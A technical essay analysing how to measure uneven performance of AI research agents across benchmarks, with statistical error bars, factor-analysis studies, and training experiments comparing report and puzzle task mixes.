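QUEST-30B scores 74.1 on LiveResearchBench and 24.6 on HLE. The gap doesn't directly measure how much better the agent is at reports than at exam questions, because the two benchmarks use different scales and HLE is hard for every agent that Xie and colleagues compared. To judge whether an agent is uneven, we need a measure of spread that accounts for differences in scale and difficulty.

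### Why raw scores look uneven

The simplest measure of spread is the standard deviation of an agent's scores, which is roughly their typical distance from the agent's own average. Across QUEST's eight benchmarks, it is 15.0 for Tongyi DeepResearch, 16.6 for QUEST-30B and 18.9 for OpenResearcher. Tongyi DeepResearch is the most even of the three by this measure, but it comes last on BrowseComp-Plus and LiveResearchBench, while QUEST-30B never comes last. QUEST-35B outscores Tongyi DeepResearch on all eight benchmarks but has a larger standard deviation, 15.6.

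A formula from the research institute Epoch AI helps to explain this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Suppose an agent with an ability of 0 takes three benchmarks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with α = 1. It scores 73%, 50% and 27%. The standard deviation of these scores is 18.9, the same as OpenResearcher's, even though the agent's ability is the same on all three. The scores also depend on α, so if it were 3 on the hardest benchmark, the agent would score 5% there instead of 27%.

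Some scores also mean different things on different benchmarks. DeepResearch Bench scores are relative to a reference report, so competent agents tend to get similar scores. The scores of the three agents with about 30 billion parameters span 9.9 points there and 35.0 on WideSearch.

*ReLE* (2026), a test of Chinese language models on 22 capabilities, adjusts for difficulty before it measures spread. It estimates the difficulty of each capability from the average score of ten top models, then divides the standard deviation of a model's adjusted scores by their mean. This is better than using raw scores, but the result depends on the ten models. If all ten were weak at reports, reports would look hard, and the adjustment would hide the same weakness in other models.

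### Comparing agents on each benchmark

Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare agents on one benchmark at a time. The gap to best is the highest score among the compared agents minus this agent's score:

gap(agent, benchmark) = best score on the benchmark − agent's score

The table gives the gaps for the three agents of about 30 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | QUEST-30B |
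|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0 | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 10.3 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 0 |
| WideSearch | 16.9 | 35.0 | 0 |
| HLE | 0 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| GAIA | 0 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4.8 | 9.9 | 0 |
| LiveResearchBench | 17.8 | 12.8 | 0 |

On average, QUEST-30B is 2.9 points behind the best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch 7.7 and OpenResearcher 13.6. This mean gap measures how good an agent is relative to the others, but not how evenly it performs across benchmarks. An agent that trailed by exactly 10 points on every benchmark would have a mean gap of 10 and no spread. The standard deviation of the gaps measures spread. It is 3.3 for QUEST-30B, 7.0 for Tongyi DeepResearch and 9.5 for OpenResearcher.

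The worst-case gap is an agent's largest gap on any benchmark. It suits a user who cannot predict which tasks will come up and wants to avoid a bad failure. The worst-case gap is 8.3 points for QUEST-30B (on HLE), 17.8 for Tongyi DeepResearch (on LiveResearchBench) and 35.0 for OpenResearcher (on WideSearch). Because this measure uses only one of the eight results, a single unusual score can determine it. OpenResearcher's large gap on WideSearch, for example, could come partly from badly formatted tables.

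Another weakness of all gaps in points is that the same difference in ability can produce a large gap on a moderately hard benchmark and a small one on a very hard benchmark. Under Ho and colleagues' formula with α = 1, two agents with abilities of 0 and 1 are 23 points apart on a benchmark of difficulty 0, but only 7 points apart on one of difficulty 3.

Ranks avoid this problem because they depend only on order. QUEST-30B ranks first on four benchmarks and second on the other four, for a mean rank of 1.5. Tongyi DeepResearch averages 1.9 and OpenResearcher 2.6. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight agent benchmarks, results on a subset of tasks predict the ranking of agents better than they predict absolute scores. But ranks discard the size of each lead, so Tongyi DeepResearch's lead of two questions on GAIA counts as much as QUEST-30B's 16.9-point lead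 on WideSearch.

Standardised scores keep some information about size. For each benchmark, we subtract the compared agents' average score and divide by the standard deviation of their scores:

z = (agent's score − average score on the benchmark) / standard deviation on the benchmark

A z of 1 means one standard deviation above the average agent. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each point more weight on benchmarks where the agents' scores are close together. Tongyi DeepResearch's 1.9-point lead over QUEST-30B on GAIA becomes 0.66 standard deviations, while QUEST-30B's 16.9-point lead on WideSearch becomes 1.18. The GAIA lead counts more than half as much as the WideSearch lead, even though it may well be due to luck.

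| Measure | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | 42.8 | 36.9 | 47.6 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | 15.0 | 18.9 | 16.6 |
| Mean gap to best | 7.7 | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| Worst gap | 17.8 | 35.0 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of gaps | 7.0 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Mean rank | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Mean standardised score | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation of standardised scores | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

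Tongyi DeepResearch is the most even agent by raw scores and the least even by standardised scores. QUEST-30B is the most even after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, using either gaps or standardised scores. With only three agents, though, each agent's score heavily affects the average and standard deviation on each benchmark.

### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

The measures so far compare finished agents. To study what training does, we can test a model before and after training and calculate a transfer ratio:

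transfer ratio = average gain on held-out tasks / average gain on trained tasks

If training adds 10 points on the kinds of tasks it covers and 4 points on others, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the gains carry over fully.

A higher ratio does not always mean a better agent. A weaker recipe that added 2 points on trained tasks and 1.6 on held-out tasks would have a ratio of 0.8, but the first recipe would still produce the better agent on both. When the gain on trained tasks is close to zero, small errors can make the ratio huge or reverse its sign. If both sets of scores fall, the ratio is positive even though training made the agent worse. The ratio also treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on another. It is therefore reliable only when read alongside the two gains.

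*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a different before-and-after measure, the correlation between a model's scores across domains under normal conditions and its scores after a change, such as the removal of tools. A correlation near 1 means the profile has kept its shape. A model whose scores all fell by half would still have a perfect correlation, so the paper adds a second measure for the average score.

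For research agents, the scores would need to be adjusted for benchmark difficulty before calculating the correlation. The raw scores of Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST-30B have a correlation of 0.83 across the eight benchmarks, although the two agents have quite different strengths. Both score high on GAIA and low on Mind2Web 2, as most agents would.

### How the choice of agents and benchmarks changes the result

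An agent's gaps, ranks and standardised scores can all change when someone adds another agent to the table, even though its raw scores stay the same. If we add QUEST-35B to the three agents above, QUEST-30B's mean gap rises from 2.9 to 7.1 and its worst gap from 8.3 to 12.8.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a way to compare two agents that doesn't depend on which other agents are in the table. It counts the benchmarks on which each of the two does at least as well as the other. For example, QUEST-30B beats Tongyi DeepResearch on five of eight benchmarks. The count still depends on which benchmarks are chosen.

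The table below shows the mean gap recalculated for different selections. All rows except the last compare only the three agents with about 30 billion parameters.

| Selection | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight benchmarks | 7.7 | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| Without Mind2Web 2 and DeepResearch Bench | 7.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Six objective benchmarks | 6.5 | 14.3 | 3.9 |
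| Two open-ended benchmarks | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0 |
| Objective and open-ended, equal weight | 8.9 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus, HLE and GAIA | 2.6 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| All eight, with QUEST-35B added | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 |

QUEST-30B's lead in the averages barely changes without Mind2Web 2 and DeepResearch Bench, whose grading criteria QUEST's developers borrowed for training. Its mean raw score on the other six benchmarks is still the highest, at 51.2, against 47.6 for Tongyi DeepResearch and 40.9 for OpenResearcher. Xie and colleagues also stress that QUEST-30B is best on four of the eight benchmarks, but that result depends more on the two excluded benchmarks. Of the remaining six, Tongyi DeepResearch leads on three, QUEST-30B on two and OpenResearcher on one. In a direct comparison, QUEST-30B and Tongyi DeepResearch each beat the other on three.

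Averaging objective and open-ended tasks separately shows differences that are not visible in the overall mean. On objective tasks, the mean raw scores are 43.6 for QUEST-30B, 41.0 for Tongyi DeepResearch and 33.1 for OpenResearcher. On open-ended tasks, QUEST-30B averages 59.7, while the other two both average about 48.4. QUEST-30B's advantage over Tongyi DeepResearch therefore comes mostly from open-ended tasks, and OpenResearcher trails Tongyi DeepResearch only on objective tasks.

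On the four short-answer benchmarks alone, the top two agents swap places, and Tongyi DeepResearch has the smaller mean gap. Adding more short-answer benchmarks to the suite will move the overall average in its favor. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus already share questions, so a simple average counts those questions in two of its eight scores.

No set of weights is neutral. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that equal weights misstate the reliability people experience, because they encounter some kinds of task much more often than others. A company that wants only reports should look at the open-ended row, and one that looks up single facts should care more about BrowseComp. If we don't know what future tasks will look like, showing how the result changes across several sets of weights is more informative than defending one.

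### How much of a gap could be luck?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats these questions as a random sample from a much larger set. For questions that are either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error of a difference between two agents, if we treat their results as independent, is

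SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A 95% confidence interval for the difference between two agents' scores extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that difference. On BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points for each agent's score and 1.9 points for the difference. On GAIA, with 103 questions, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points.

The intervals below assume one run per task. WideSearch and the two report benchmarks allow partial credit. For their scores, the formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the true intervals should be narrower.

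| Benchmark | Tasks | QUEST-30B minus Tongyi DeepResearch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | −6.4 | −10.2 to −2.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | +3.7 | −1.1 to +8.5 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 120 | +11.9 | +1.4 to +22.4 |
| WideSearch | 200 | +16.9 | +7.3 to +26.5 |
| HLE | 2,158 | −8.3 | −11.0 to −5.6 |
| GAIA | 103 | −1.9 | −14.4 to +10.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | +4.8 | −8.9 to +18.5 |
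| LiveResearchBench | 100 | +17.8 | +4.8 to +30.8 |

Tongyi DeepResearch clearly leads on BrowseComp and HLE, and QUEST-30B clearly leads on WideSearch and LiveResearchBench. The GAIA result is consistent with a large lead for either agent, and distinguishing a 1.9-point difference from noise would take about 4,500 questions. On Mind2Web 2, QUEST-30B's lead of 11.9 points is only just clear. Its score of 28.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 120, so it may be an average over several runs, which would make the interval a little narrower. We can't judge the DeepResearch Bench result without the scores of individual reports, because those scores may vary much less than the upper limit allows.

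#### Paired comparison

The calculation above ignores the fact that both agents answered the same questions. If they tend to find the same questions hard, a difficult set lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. This is equivalent to

SE of paired difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

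where r is the correlation between the two agents' results.

On GAIA, Tongyi DeepResearch's score corresponds to 73 correct answers and QUEST-30B's to about 71. If Tongyi DeepResearch correctly answered the same 71 questions and two more, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points. If it instead got 22 questions right that QUEST-30B missed, and missed 20 that QUEST-30B got right, the totals would be the same but the standard error would be 6.3 points. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

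Pairing could change some conclusions. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for BrowseComp-Plus would narrow to between 0.3 and 7.1 points, which just excludes zero, so QUEST-30B's lead there would be clear. The interval for Mind2Web 2 would run from 4.4 to 19.4 points. An outside tester can get the results needed for pairing by running both agents.

#### Repeated runs

An agent's results on the same questions can also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

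The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that testers need about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

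Research agents may vary even more, because the live web changes between runs and many agents condense their history. Bjarnason and colleagues deliberately excluded condensing from their experiment.

Repeated runs can't make up for a small set of questions. DeepSWE-preview's results had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, while the standard-error formula gives 2.1 points for a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks. The formula covers both the choice of tasks and the random variation in a single run, so the random variation accounts for about half of the variance. The other half would remain after any number of runs. In Miller's example, the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs per question then reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Even a two-thirds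 reduction would leave a standard error of 3.7 points for the GAIA comparison, about twice the gap.

Published error bars may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One known cause is related questions, such as several about the same passage. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

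#### Many comparisons at once

When two agents do not really differ, a 95% interval for their difference wrongly excludes zero about one time in 20. Across eight independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 34%. Comparing all three pairs of agents on each benchmark gives 24 comparisons, and the chance would rise to about 71% if those comparisons were independent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With eight benchmarks, the threshold for each result falls from 5% to about 0.6%. Holm's less severe method applies that threshold to the strongest result and loosens it for each weaker one. QUEST-30B's lead on Mind2Web 2 fails both tests, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time. The BrowseComp, HLE and WideSearch differences pass both. If we use the upper limit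 for its error, the LiveResearchBench difference passes Holm's test but narrowly fails Bonferroni's.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 19% of the simulations produced at least one false difference, compared with 4% after a Bonferroni correction. The paper also compares six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ before correction, and three did after it. Tukey's test, which accounts for all the pairs together, is another option when every model answers every question.

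Noise also inflates the gap to best, because the top score may be partly luck. If three agents were equally good at GAIA and their errors were independent, the highest of their three scores would on average be about 4 points above their true level. Their gaps to best would then average about 4 points, with no real difference between the agents. The inflation grows with the number of agents compared. It is larger still for the worst gap, because that is the largest of eight noisy gaps.

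#### From these benchmarks to others

Averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise from the choice of questions. QUEST-30B's mean raw score is 4.8 points above Tongyi DeepResearch's, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.3. This is good evidence that QUEST-30B would also average higher on new questions from the same eight benchmarks.

This comparison is weaker evidence about other benchmarks, because the difference between the agents ranges from −8.3 to +17.8 points across the eight tested. If we treat those eight as a random sample of possible benchmarks, the interval for the average difference widens to between −3.6 and 13.2 points. QUEST's developers chose the benchmarks, so they are not a random sample, but the wider interval is closer to what we need for unfamiliar tasks. More questions would not narrow it much; that would take more benchmarks, or agents that differ more consistently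 across them.

### Do we need a profile at all?

A single number could replace the whole profile if agents that did well on one benchmark also did well on all the others. Researchers have tested this idea on general language models with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study intelligence tests. It looks for a few hidden factors that could explain the correlations among many test scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

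Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores collected in July 2026 from a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The scores were complete for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar result for 156 models from the same leaderboard. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger first component, but in only 19 models.

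In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed a much larger group of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of a single reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

| Source | Models | Tests | Share explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance |
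| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance |

Shared variance is the part of each score's variation that goes along with variation in scores on other benchmarks, so the first percentage is not directly comparable with the rest. The Kearns percentage is the one Zhu reports. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for one factor, although up to three factors in its data were stronger than chance would produce.

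The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule used to choose it. The rule Zhu used kept only one. Zhu also predicted each model's score on a professional-work benchmark from its other scores. A simple average of those scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with a different kind of prediction method. For general models, a single number therefore captures most of the variation in scores, with some evidence that it misses a little.

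### Why specialised agents can still differ

The uneven profiles in QUEST's table are consistent with these studies, because a dominant factor describes a particular group of models. The groups above include both weak and strong models, and strong models tend to beat weak ones at everything. Suppose that general ability accounts for 75% of the variance on a benchmark and specific skills for 25%. If we include only models of similar overall strength, so that the variance from general ability is a tenth as large, its share falls to 7.5 parts out of 32.5, or 23%. Most of the differences between these models then come from specific skills.

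Research agents are close to this second situation. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher and QUEST-30B are all about the same size, and two of them share a base model. Release date plays a similar role in Zhu's data, because newer models tend to be better at everything. The first factor explained 74.5% of the shared variance before adjusting for release date and 59.6% after, but the sample was too small to rule out that the true reduction was zero.

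Models that score about the same on general tests can also differ widely on agent tasks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Versions of these models trained to follow instructions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Specialised training might weaken the general factor. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence.

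Even with a strong general factor, unusual results can be informative. Ho and colleagues predict each score from a model's overall ability and the benchmark's difficulty, then examine the prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The prediction errors are probably the best measure of spread in principle, because they account for each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply its scores rise with ability, without using any single competing model as the standard.

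There are too few research agents to fit such a model well. Haznitrama and colleagues consider more than 100 models necessary for a valid factor analysis. In Xie and colleagues' table, only four agents have scores on all eight benchmarks. Two of these are versions of QUEST, which was trained on recorded runs of a third, Tongyi DeepResearch, so the four are not independent.

In a principal component analysis of the three agents of about 30 billion parameters, the first component explains 66% of the variance. This doesn't show a general factor, because with three agents the share can't be lower than 50%, and random scores on eight benchmarks would also give a share of about 66% on average.

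A more practical approach would be to run many general models on the research benchmarks in a single harness and use their scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how steeply its scores rise with ability. Testers could then run the few specialised agents in the same harness and see where each one does better or worse than its overall ability predicts.

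## Training experiments that change the mix of tasks

Finished agents such as Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST-30B differ in many ways, so we can't tell from their scores how much of QUEST-30B's lead on report writing comes from training on it. To find out, we would need to know how the same model would have scored after training on other tasks.

Developers can get the missing score by training several copies of one base model on different tasks, then testing them all with the same harness, questions and grader. Subtracting one copy's score from another's cancels out whatever the copies have in common, such as the base model's knowledge. The remaining difference comes from the training data, plus chance. This only works if the developers keep everything else the same. If one copy also trains for longer, we can't separate the effect of its data from the effect of the extra training.

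### Reports, puzzles or both

*KARL* comes closest to this design. Databricks' researchers trained three versions of GLM 4.5 Air and tested them on the six tasks of KARLBench. They trained the report model only on biomedical report tasks like those in TREC-Biogen, the puzzle model only on many-clue questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus, and the joint model on both. None of the three was trained on the other four tasks.

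GLM 4.5 Air wrote its own practice questions and answers after seeing four sample questions and exploring the document collection by vector search. It attempted each question eight times. The researchers discarded questions that it always or never got right, and a separate model removed ambiguous questions and wrong answers. After a round of training, the improved model wrote and attempted a new set. The joint model trained on 1,218 puzzles and 6,270 report tasks in the first round, and on 1,336 puzzles and 11,371 report tasks in the second. Puzzles take far more steps, so the two kinds of task contributed about the same amount of text.

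Training adjusts the probability that the model will repeat each attempt. The target is

β ln(new probability / old probability) = r − V

where r is the attempt's reward and β limits how far one round can move the model. V is a benchmark value for the question, calculated from all eight attempts:

V = β ln(average of e^(r/β))

Suppose two of eight attempts at a puzzle succeed and earn 1, the other six earn 0, and β is 1. V is then 0.36. The target makes each successful attempt 1.9 times as likely and each failure 0.7 times as likely, so the chance of success rises from 25% to 48%. If all eight attempts earned the same reward, r would equal V and nothing would change, which is why questions of that kind are useless for training. (The researchers set β separately in the two formulas, but the principle is the same.)

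The table shows the scores, with the change from GLM 4.5 Air in brackets.

| Benchmark | GLM 4.5 Air | Report model | Puzzle model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Biogen | 66.0 | 85.0 (+19.0) | 68.0 (+2.0) | 80.2 (+14.2) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 42.2 (−2.5) | 59.6 (+14.9) | 58.5 (+13.8) |
| FinanceBench | 72.7 | 68.3 (−4.4) | 77.0 (+4.3) | 76.0 (+3.3) |
| FreshStack | 52.9 | 56.7 (+3.8) | 51.6 (−1.3) | 55.2 (+2.3) |
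| QAMPARI | 45.9 | 50.8 (+4.9) | 44.1 (−1.8) | 47.8 (+1.9) |
| PMBench | 33.4 | 37.5 (+4.1) | 32.4 (−1.0) | 35.7 (+2.3) |
| Average of last four | 51.2 | 53.3 (+2.1) | 51.3 (+0.1) | 53.7 (+2.5) |

Training on reports raised report scores by 19.0 points but did not improve puzzle scores, while training on puzzles raised puzzle scores by 14.9 points and barely improved report scores. Both gains are too large to be due to chance, even though the tests had only 65 report questions and 230 puzzles. Because all three models started from the same weights, this is much better evidence than a score table for the effect of training data on which tasks an agent does well.

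On the held-out tasks, practice at reports helped on FreshStack, QAMPARI and PMBench, where answers have several parts, and hurt on FinanceBench, where the answer is a single fact or figure. Practice at puzzles did the reverse on all four. The researchers do not discuss this pattern. The form of the answer seems to matter more than the subject, since biomedical reports have little in common with software documentation or lists of football champions. Qwen and MiniMax showed a similar split when compared with GLM, but we knew nothing about their training data. Most of these changes are individually small enough to be noise, though, and we noticed the pattern only after inspecting the results, so confirming it would require a fresh set of tasks.

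### Does a mixture generalize better?

Databricks' researchers write that models trained on varied search tasks generalize "substantially better" than those trained for a single benchmark. We can check this claim with the transfer ratio, which is the gain on held-out benchmarks divided by the gain on the benchmarks the model was trained for.

| Model | Gain on trained tasks | Gain on four held-out tasks | Transfer ratio | Worst held-out change |
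|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report model | 19.0 | 2.1 | 0.11 | −4.4 |
| Puzzle model | 14.9 | 0.1 | below 0.01 | −1.8 |
| Joint model | 14.0 | 2.5 | 0.18 | +1.9 |

The joint model kept about 18% of its trained gain on the held-out tasks. Its average score there was much higher than the puzzle model's but only 0.4 points higher than the report model's, so adding puzzles to the reports improved average performance on unfamiliar tasks very little. On that measure, "substantially better" is accurate only for the comparison with the puzzle model.

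Joint training did prevent losses. The joint model improved on all four held-out tasks, while the report model lost 4.4 points on FinanceBench and the puzzle model lost a little on three tasks. Avoiding such losses may matter more than the 0.4 points to someone who can't predict which tasks will come up. Mixing tasks may help more by keeping the model from adapting too closely to one form of answer than by teaching it a general skill.

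The held-out gain is also uncertain. If we apply the standard-error formula to the four tasks and treat the models' results as independent, the 95% interval for the joint model's gain runs from about −3.2 to 8.1 points. This is an upper limit on the uncertainty, because three of the tasks give partial credit and all the models answered the same questions. More than half of the variance comes from PMBench, which has 57 questions. The scores can't establish a 0.4-point difference between two models.

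The comparison is also uneven because the report model had three rounds of training and the joint model had two. Over its three rounds, the report model's QAMPARI score kept rising and its FreshStack score dipped before recovering, so a third round might have changed the joint model's held-out scores too. The researchers plot those two tasks as evidence of general improvement, but the plot omits FinanceBench, where the report model ended up worse than GLM 4.5 Air.

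The trained gains may be somewhat overstated, especially for reports. For the puzzles, the researchers took sample questions from 600 they had set aside and tested on the other 230. For the reports, they took the samples from the 65 test questions, then removed any practice question that copied or closely paraphrased one. The model also practiced on the same document collections it used in the tests. Its trained scores therefore measure performance on new questions in a very familiar setting. A stricter test would probably show a smaller trained gain, and so a higher transfer ratio.

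### What the model learned from practice

Better scores on puzzles could come from better searching, better condensing of earlier work, or better use of the evidence. In Databricks' harness, the agent condenses its own history when the text grows too long, and the training rewards this step along with the rest. To separate the effects of searching and condensing, Databricks' researchers had one model search while another condensed, and measured the share of BrowseComp-Plus questions answered correctly.

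| Model that searches | GLM 4.5 Air condenses | Puzzle model condenses |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44% | 54% |
| Puzzle model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the note-taker raised GLM's score by 10 points, while replacing only the searcher raised it by 2. Most of the 13-point improvement therefore came from learning what to keep from a long search.

GLM's median attempt at a practice puzzle took 50 steps, compared with 4 for a practice report. This difference could help explain why practice at puzzles carried over so poorly. An agent that finishes in a few steps rarely needs to condense anything, so if the held-out tasks also need only short searches, the puzzle model would have had little use for condensing, its main new skill. We could test this by adding a held-out benchmark with long searches but a different form of answer, such as a large table.

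The joint model also got better at using evidence. On 87 puzzles, GLM and the joint model after each round of training found every required document in two separate attempts. The share of correct answers on these puzzles rose from 53% before training to 64% after the first round and 71% after the second.

Calculation did not improve. In one question about sports statistics, the joint model had already retrieved the numbers it needed, but it kept searching for a page that gave the total and gave up after 13 queries. Neither kind of practice task required much arithmetic, and the researchers suggest adding tasks that do. They also found that the joint model gave up early more often than GLM. They suspect that it had learned to associate short searches with correct answers, which might hurt its performance on unfamiliar tasks that need long searches.

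### Many attempts at each question

Databricks' researchers also tested the joint model with extra computing power. The model attempts a question several times in parallel, then reads the final answers and writes a new one, which can combine parts of different attempts. It can search again if necessary. With five attempts on PMBench, the new answer was better than all five originals 23.7% of the time.

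| Attempts per question | Two trained tasks | Four held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4 | 53.7 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 59.6 |
| 10 | 77.1 | 62.7 |
| 20 | 78.1 | 63.0 |

With ten attempts, the joint model slightly beats Claude Opus 4.6's single-attempt average of 62.3 on the held-out tasks. The researchers describe this as amplifying the model's ability to generalize. But GLM 4.5 Air also improves with more attempts. With 20 attempts each, the joint model leads GLM by 5.9 points on TREC-Biogen, its largest lead, and by 1.9 on FinanceBench, its smallest. Its average lead on the four held-out tasks is therefore between 1.9 and 4.9 points.

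So most of the rise from 53.7 to 63.0 comes from the extra attempts rather than from training. These figures imply that an untrained GLM with 20 attempts scores at least 58 on the held-out tasks, which is more than the joint model scores with one attempt. However, the untrained GLM runs roughly 20 times as many searches.

Extra attempts also raise the transfer ratio, mainly by shrinking the gain on the trained tasks. With 20 attempts, the joint model's average gain over GLM is at most 5.9 points on the trained tasks and at least 1.9 on the held-out tasks, so the ratio is at least 0.32, compared with 0.18. On TREC-Biogen, the joint model's lead fell from 14.2 points to 5.9. In effect, much of what GLM learned from training on reports was to do in one attempt what it could already do in 20.

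The researchers found evidence that training also added new abilities. They gave the report model and GLM several attempts at each TREC-Biogen question and counted only the best. The report model's best of two attempts beat GLM's best of 16. But the report model was trained on this task, so the test doesn't show whether new abilities carried over to other tasks.

### Imitation and reward

The method of training can matter as much as the mix of tasks. Databricks' researchers compared RL with SFT. For SFT, they recorded 8 to 16 runs per practice question from their two specialists, the report model and the puzzle model. They then trained a fresh copy of GLM 4.5 Air to imitate these runs.

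With parallel attempts, the model trained by imitation improved from 69.1 to 75.3 on the trained tasks but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on the held-out ones. The joint model, trained with RL, improved on both. The researchers conclude that imitation teaches behavior suited to particular tasks, while RL develops more general search skills.

This conclusion is uncertain because the starting figure of 59.4 may or may not be a single-attempt score. The joint model scores 53.7 on the held-out tasks with one attempt. If 59.4 is also a single-attempt score, imitation raised GLM's held-out average by 8.2 points, more than three times as much as RL did. Imitation would then be the better method when only one attempt is allowed, and RL would be better only with many. If 59.4 already includes several attempts, the figures don't show how the two methods compare with one. Until this is resolved, the experiment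 supports only the claim that the joint model gained more from extra attempts on unfamiliar tasks and ended up about 3 points ahead.

QUEST (Xie et al.) also compares imitation with reward, testing four versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: the base model, one with SFT alone, one with mid-training before SFT, and one with RL added at the end. SFT raised scores on most objective benchmarks but lowered them on the open-ended ones. Mid-training improved the results overall. RL then substantially raised the open-ended scores, while scores on HLE and GAIA fell slightly.

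The mix of tasks is unlikely to explain why SFT made reports worse and RL made them better, because open-ended tasks made up similar shares of the SFT tasks (28%) and the RL tasks (24%). A model learns different things from copying someone else's report than from being rewarded for improving its own. The recorded runs used for SFT came from Tongyi DeepResearch, which has an older base model, so Qwen3.5 may have lost some of its own skill by copying them. This explanation is less certain because GPT-5.2 had polished the reports.

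#### How QUEST rewards reports

QUEST's reward is R = 0.75s + 0.25fs, where s is the rubric score and f is the share of citations that are supported. For a given s, supported citations can raise the reward by at most a third. GPT-5-mini labels each citation as supported, unsupported or unknown, and f leaves out the unknown ones. An agent with four supported citations, one unsupported and 15 unknown gets an f of 0.8, the same as an agent with four supported, one unsupported and none unknown, so the reward gives agents little reason to avoid sources that the grader can't assess.

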